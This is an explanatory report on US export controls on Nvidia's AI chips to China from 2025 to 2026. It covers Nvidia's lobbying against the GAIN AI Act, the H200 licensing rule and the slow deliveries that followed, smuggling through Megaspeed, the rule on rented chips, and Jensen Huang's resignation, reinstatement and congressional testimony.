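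Accounts differ on how Teter's team worked. Cryptopolitan writes that Nvidia avoided big industry associations. But in December 2026, CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* described Teter as a longtime board member of the Semiconductor Industry Association who helped direct nearly $10.5m of lobbying there to preserve the industry's ability to sell technology to China.

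Nvidia cannot literally have avoided this association, because it was a charter member. The association had also attacked the diffusion rule in January 2025, as Nvidia did. Cryptopolitan may have blurred a narrower point, perhaps that Nvidia preferred to argue for the H20 and H200 under its own name. The association spends on behalf of many chip companies, so the $10.5m CBS reports for it does not measure Nvidia's own spending. The CBS headline describes Teter as running the campaign, but the article says he was helping to run it.

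CBS's sources said Teter spoke several times a day to government officials, including Lutnick. Huang testified that he met Lutnick only a handful of times a year. If both accounts are right, much of what the FT credits to Huang's personal touch was Teter's daily work.

### Congress and the GAIN AI Act

Teter's team had one clear target in Congress in the autumn of 2025, the GAIN AI Act. The bill would have made chipmakers offer their powerful AI chips to American customers before selling them to China or any other country under a US arms embargo. Its supporters wanted companies to show they had no domestic backlog before exporting, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* (2025).

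The act would have required Nvidia to serve American customers first, but would not have formally banned sales to China. With a $500bn backlog of orders, though, Nvidia might never have got to its Chinese customers. The act's strictness would have depended on whether an American order for Blackwell chips counted as a reason to hold back an H200. Nvidia responded that it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world. If that was true, a duty to serve Americans first should have been little burden.

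The Senate put the measure into its version of the annual defence bill in October, but legislators had removed it by 3 December. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) describes the removal as a massive lobbying win for Nvidia. White House officials, like Nvidia, had urged Congress to drop the measure.

Huang was at the Capitol that day. He met Trump, then Republican senators (Brown, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators*). He told reporters that Nvidia supported export controls and that American companies should have the best chips and the most chips, and have them first. He also called the GAIN AI Act worse for the country than the diffusion rule. That criticism is hard to reconcile with his statement that American companies should have chips first, since the act would have required this.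 Huang's support for export controls seems to have meant accepting limits on Nvidia's newest products and opposing nearly every other limit then under discussion.

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls, complained that Huang was mostly meeting Republicans. John Kennedy, a Republican on the committee, skipped the meeting and said Huang was not an objective source on sales to China. The next day, senators from both parties introduced a bill that would make the Commerce Department refuse licences for stronger chips for 30 months.

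### Why Trump approved the H200

Huang and Trump talked about export controls on 3 December, but Huang gave no details and said he was unsure whether China would accept the H200, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia’s Huang Unsure Whether China Would Accept H200 Chips* (2025). On 8 December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the chip to "approved customers" in China and that the government would take 25%. Other American chipmakers could apply on the same terms.

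The idea cannot have started at that meeting, because Bloomberg had reported on 21 November, three weeks after Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce, that officials were considering H200 sales. Trump chose the H200 because he concluded that Huawei already offered systems of comparable performance, according to the single unnamed source in Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025). His officials had considered everything from selling China no AI chips to flooding the market and overwhelming Huawei. Huang may still have influenced the decision, since he had been making the point about Huawei all year, but in this account Trump chose among options that his staff had drawn up.

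Despite his access to Trump, Huang did not win approval for Blackwell, Nvidia's best product, which he had said in October he hoped to sell in China. The Wall Street Journal reported that Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, and other senior advisers persuaded Trump not to raise the matter with Xi. In December, Trump approved the H200, Nvidia's second-best product, over the opposition of national security officials, but left Blackwell out.

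The best evidence of Huang's influence is on price, where both men have described Trump giving ground. Trump said he had wanted 20% for the H20 and settled for 15%, and Huang testified that Trump began at 50% for the H200 and came down to 25%. But Trump, a former property developer, may have opened at 50% hoping to get 25%.

Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, called the H200 deal proof that the president was "badly advised". Greg Allen of CSIS had made a fuller case against such sales to a Senate subcommittee. He argued that without the controls, China might well have been the first country to build a cluster of a million AI chips, and he quoted a Tencent executive who had said in May 2025 that limited computing resources were the company's most severe problem. Nvidia replied to critics of the approval that selling to commercial customers vetted by the Commerce Department struck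 a "thoughtful balance". Robert O'Brien, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, defended the company, arguing that the American market alone could not absorb the chips of Nvidia, Intel and AMD. Nvidia's full order book in late 2025 weakens that argument.

The public may never learn what Huang told Trump in private. The FT counted at least six private meetings in 2025, as well as phone calls. Huang testified that he usually left the room to take Trump's calls alone, never emailed him and routinely removed text messages. Asked whether he had deleted any from Trump or Lutnick, he said he did not recall.

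## What followed the H200 approval: stalled licences, smuggling and Congress

After Trump's announcement of 8 December 2025, Nvidia could not ship H200s to China until BIS changed its licensing policy and approved individual buyers, and Beijing let the chips in. Washington had cleared the first buyers by May 2026. In November, most of the H200s that Nvidia had made for China were sitting in Hong Kong, and Congress was preparing to question Huang about chips that may have reached China without permission.

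### The January rule

On 13 January 2026, BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. According to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), the exporter must show that the sale will not reduce the chipmaking capacity available to American customers, that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chip.

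Nvidia had opposed a similar duty to American customers in the GAIN AI Act, which Congress had dropped weeks earlier. A BIS rule suited the company better than a law because the administration could relax the rule without Congress's approval.

The rule also caps total shipments to China at half of the equivalent shipments to users in the United States, according to Tang and Tran (2026) in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Buyers may not resell the chips and must name the people who will use them, including those who log in remotely. These requirements are meant to keep out military-linked and blacklisted users.

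The testing condition also lets Washington collect its 25% as a tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and each chip has to pass through an American laboratory on its way to China. Washington charges the tariff when the chip enters the US, presumably to avoid the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

Tang and Tran doubted that anyone could enforce the limits on use. A buyer can move chips after importing them or use a shell company to hide its identity, and China deliberately blurs the line between civilian and military technology. They cited an estimate that the rule would let China buy just under a million H200s.

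### Acton's February report

Three weeks after the rule came out, the FT article that carries Acton's byline reported that H200 sales were still stalled. The Commerce Department had finished its analysis, but the State Department wanted tougher restrictions to make it harder for China to use the chips against US security interests. Chinese customers were not placing orders until they knew whether they would get licences and on what terms. The FT attributed this to people familiar with the discussions, and Reuters could not immediately verify it (Tanna and Mishra, 2026, *Nvidia AI chip sales to China stalled by US security review*).

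The account fits the licensing procedure, in which other departments can hold up an application. It also fits testimony given three weeks later by David Peters, who runs export enforcement at the Commerce Department. He told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 24 February that Nvidia had yet to sell any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

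In late January, Huang was already waiting for Beijing as well as Washington, and said he hoped China would allow the sales. Reuters reported that month that China had approved a first batch for import. If both reports were right, Chinese companies had some permission from their own government and were holding back because of the Americans. That changed within a few months. Licences are confidential, so the public does not know whether the State Department got the terms it wanted.

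### Ten licensed buyers and no deliveries

By mid-May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* attributes this to Reuters, which had spoken to three people briefed on the licences. The combined limit was about 750,000 chips, with nearly as much computing power as a million of Huawei's best chips by the measure used for export controls.

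None had arrived. Beijing had told technology companies earlier in the year to pause their orders while China's cabinet reviewed how much the country depended on American chips. Huang had told investors in March that Nvidia had Chinese purchase orders and had restarted production, so at least some customers were no longer waiting, as they had been in Acton's article.

The White House had left Huang off the delegation for Trump's upcoming meeting with Xi in Beijing. People in Washington saw this as an attempt to avoid a fight with Republican China hawks. Trump then changed his mind, phoned Huang and picked him up in Alaska, where Air Force One was refuelling. A former Taiwanese legislator told Semafor that Trump wanted Huang at the table as a "bargaining chip".

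On 14 July, two months after the trip, Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that "very few" H200s had shipped to China and called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

The first sizeable deliveries came in the summer. The FT reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. The FT report is not among the three articles known to carry Acton's name. It put each company's allowance at up to 100,000 chips, a third more than Reuters had reported. It also said Beijing wanted buyers to keep most of their allowance in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

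### How many H200s China received

Nvidia sold $2.4bn of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, all from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, gave investors the figure on 17 November and said Nvidia had since stopped shipping these products to China. She did not say why or for how long. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and that about 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

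Nobody has published a total for deliveries, but a rough upper estimate is about 100,000 chips, or 14% of the 750,000 ceiling. Anthropic's figures for the diffusion rule, $40m for 1,700 chips, imply a price of about $23,500 per chip, and $2.4bn would buy about 100,000 chips at that price. Ten buyers with 10,000 chips each would give the same total. The actual number is probably lower, since "several" companies may mean fewer than ten, and the $2.4bn may include complete servers or other Hopper products. If only ByteDance and Tencent are counted, the share falls below 3%.

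At the same price, the chips in Hong Kong would be worth about $14bn, so Nvidia cannot have counted most of them as sold. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the stock there should already have received the American licence it needed, but it lacked Beijing's permission.

The $2.4bn figure is a little less reliable than most of Nvidia's figures. In early December the company told the US securities regulator that its investigation into Huang's actions had found weaknesses in its financial controls, and that it was delaying its quarterly filings. Kress gave investors the figure, but for now no filed report supports it.

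Beijing's handling of the H200 weakens Huang's argument that Chinese developers will stay with Nvidia if Washington lets them. Tang and Tran cited early 2026 reports that Chinese regulators were approving some imports only if the buyer also bought domestic chips, in a ratio of 70 to 30, and were telling companies to avoid foreign chips unless strictly necessary. They concluded that Beijing would use the H200 as a temporary bridge while its own industry grew. They also thought each new American condition, such as a requirement to name every user, gave China another reason to prefer its own chips. The H200 may therefore have helped Chinese laboratories a little in 2026 without tying them to American technology, as its sale was supposed to do.

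### Smuggling and Megaspeed

China also got Nvidia chips without licences. In July 2025 the FT's Zijing Wu and Eleanor Olcott found that at least $1bn of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after Trump tightened the controls. That is more than 40% of what Nvidia sold legally in its best quarter under the H200 licences. Smugglers may charge more per chip, so the gap in computing power could be wider than the gap in dollars.

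Congress has focused on one customer, Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore. US authorities are investigating whether it smuggled Nvidia chips to China, which Megaspeed denies, along with any other wrongdoing. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12bn in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed. But Huang told House investigators that Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed came to "a few billion dollars", according to *Jensen Huang transcript shows ‘a willful blindness’, House chairs say* (Stanciuc, 2026). The larger figure may include orders that Nvidia never filled, or servers that other manufacturers built around its chips.

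Congress treated Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive as a security question because US officials suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. Huang says he never thought she was a spy and never gave her sensitive information. He also testified that she had not lobbied him to oppose tighter export controls or to press Trump to allow sales of the H200 or Blackwell, according to NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026). No public evidence contradicts that testimony, and he had obvious commercial reasons of his own to want those sales.

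### The rule on rented chips

Huang resigned on 12 November, after press reports about the relationship. Four days later BIS filed a 132-page rule to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad that they could not import.

Under the rule, suppliers need a licence to provide chips to any data centre in the world that they know will supply "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster. Dividing by each chip's score gives about 760 H200s or 330 B200s, a small installation by the standards of companies that train large models. Networked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work among linked sites. The rule also covers chips sold earlier for another purpose. Data centres that already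 serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators. Tang and Tran noted in February that if a company could split a sensitive job across ten clusters, regulators would have to set the threshold about ten times lower to catch it. Training one large model that way is harder than running finished models, because the chips need to exchange data quickly during training.

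Officials are unlikely to have written the 132-page rule in the four days after Huang's resignation, so his departure probably did not prompt it. Morrison Foerster says the industry had expected some of the changes. The House had also already passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to put rented computing clearly under export control law. Huang's resignation and the attention on Megaspeed may still have affected when the rule appeared. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which took effect on 19 November without prior public comment.

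BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. BIS normally writes its own rules, and it did not explain the arrangement. It belongs to the department run by Lutnick, one of Huang's two main contacts in the administration. Lutnick did take part, making the finding of diversion risk behind the new licence requirements for Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries.

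The rule may also push companies to buy more hardware, including on the black market, as Tang and Tran warned would happen if renting became harder while China could still get some chips. Nvidia announced its halt in licensed shipments the day after BIS filed the rule, so the legal routes for renting and buying chips both narrowed in the same week.

### Huang's resignation and return

Huang was back as chief executive less than two weeks after he resigned. The FT reported on 15 November that he was discussing a return with allies and that two large investors wanted the board to consider it (Stan, 2026, *Jensen Huang discusses Nvidia comeback, FT says*). Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, wanted an outsider. Technology executives formed what the press called a "war room" to lobby for Huang, but the Yale management scholar Jeffrey Sonnenfeld dismissed the idea, saying "There is no comeback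 here" (Stan, 2026, *Huang’s allies form a war room*). The reinstatement surprised even Nvidia's most senior executives, according to CNA's *Inside the ‘war room’ that lobbied Donald Trump* (2026).

Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the board to take Huang back (Stanciuc, 2026, *How Trump, Vance and a war room brought Jensen Huang back*). The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *The Frantic White House Push to Get Jensen Huang Back* (2026), wrote that no US president had ever campaigned like this to get his way with a company's board. Huang partly supported this account, testifying that Vance had offered by phone to have the administration reassure the board that Huang had done nothing unlawful and that his return posed no national security risk.

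This matters for export policy because the same government decides on Nvidia's licences and was still investigating one of its customers. An assurance that Huang had broken no law could make officials reluctant to find later that Nvidia had. But the administration was divided, and Bessent opposed the return while his department was writing the rule on rented chips.

On 1 December, while House investigators were questioning Huang, Trump told reporters that Huang's statement to Congress sounded "very truthful" and that the investigators should let him "get back to business". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump plays down Blackwell export curbs as he backs Jensen Huang* that Trump also played down calls for tighter limits on Blackwell and suggested he might not mind selling it to China once Nvidia had something newer. That gives Beijing a reason to leave the H200s in Hong Kong and wait for Blackwell.

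### What Huang told Congress about smuggling

The House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Select Committee on China questioned Huang under oath for nearly 11 hours on 1 December and published the transcript three days later. He said "I do not recall" 138 times. The committees' Republican chairs, Brian Mast and John Moolenaar, accused him of "a willful blindness to his role in our national security". Moolenaar had already opposed the H20 approval in 2025.

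On 3 December Huang appeared in public before the Senate Banking Committee and told its chairman, Tim Scott, that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). This was a clear change from the spring of 2025, when Nvidia dismissed Anthropic's smuggling examples as "tall tales".

Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of misleading investors and the public by saying earlier that Nvidia had seen no sign of diversion to China. "It was not a lie," he answered, and said he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips. His answer addressed one customer, while Warren was asking about a general claim. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and Huang told senators that inspectors had the impression that Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes". Any assurance Nvidia gave after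 that June left out a customer it no longer trusted, although this does not prove that Megaspeed smuggled anything.

His two accounts of the break with Megaspeed are also hard to reconcile. On Tuesday he told the House that he had learned only afterwards that Nvidia had put the company on a "no sell" list, and that he did not know why. On Thursday he gave the Senate a reason, though he may have asked his staff in the meantime.

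In his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he believed that Nvidia "has not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting" them. This would be true even if customers had sent large numbers of chips to China, as long as Nvidia did not suspect them. The wording is sensible for a witness, because liability under export law often depends on what the seller knew, but it does little to show how many chips got through. Huang told the House that the supply chain, in which other companies build the servers and run the data centres, has "too many points of leakages".

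Warren also asked whether Nvidia's licence applications had accurately described the risk that China's military would get the chips. Huang defended the company's argument that the Chinese military was unlikely to depend on American technology, but that argument does not rule out the military using the chips.

### Nvidia's place in geopolitics

Huang told the Senate that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, NVIDIA's place in geopolitics". Taken literally, this is hard to believe, because he had spent much of 2025 making geopolitical arguments for selling more chips. In May 2025 he called the export controls a failure and praised the repeal of the diffusion rule as "a great reversal of a wrong policy", according to Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure* (2025). He had also warned Congress about Huawei's spread abroad, and exactly a year before the Senate hearing he appeared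 at the Washington think-tank event recorded in CSIS's *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025).

He then testified that he now saw more clearly the methods China and others might use to get restricted technology. This allows a narrower reading, in which he understood Nvidia as a competitor of Huawei long before he thought of it as a target for smugglers and spies. That is more plausible, though the press and Anthropic had both described the smuggling in detail by the summer of 2025.

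Huang said that export compliance was essential to national security and that the government sets policy. That commits Nvidia to obeying the controls without endorsing them, and he did not take back his view of them. His first principle, that the world's AI should run on American technology, is the same one he used to argue against the diffusion rule.

Nvidia has created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its board has set up a committee on national security and export controls. Until then Teter had run both compliance and lobbying. Huang also pointed to Fleet Intelligence, software that helps Nvidia locate its chips. It may be of limited use for the chips at issue here. Tang and Tran wrote in February that Nvidia's location checks seemed to work only on Blackwell-class chips, and that early versions of such technology could locate a chip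 only to within a few hundred miles.
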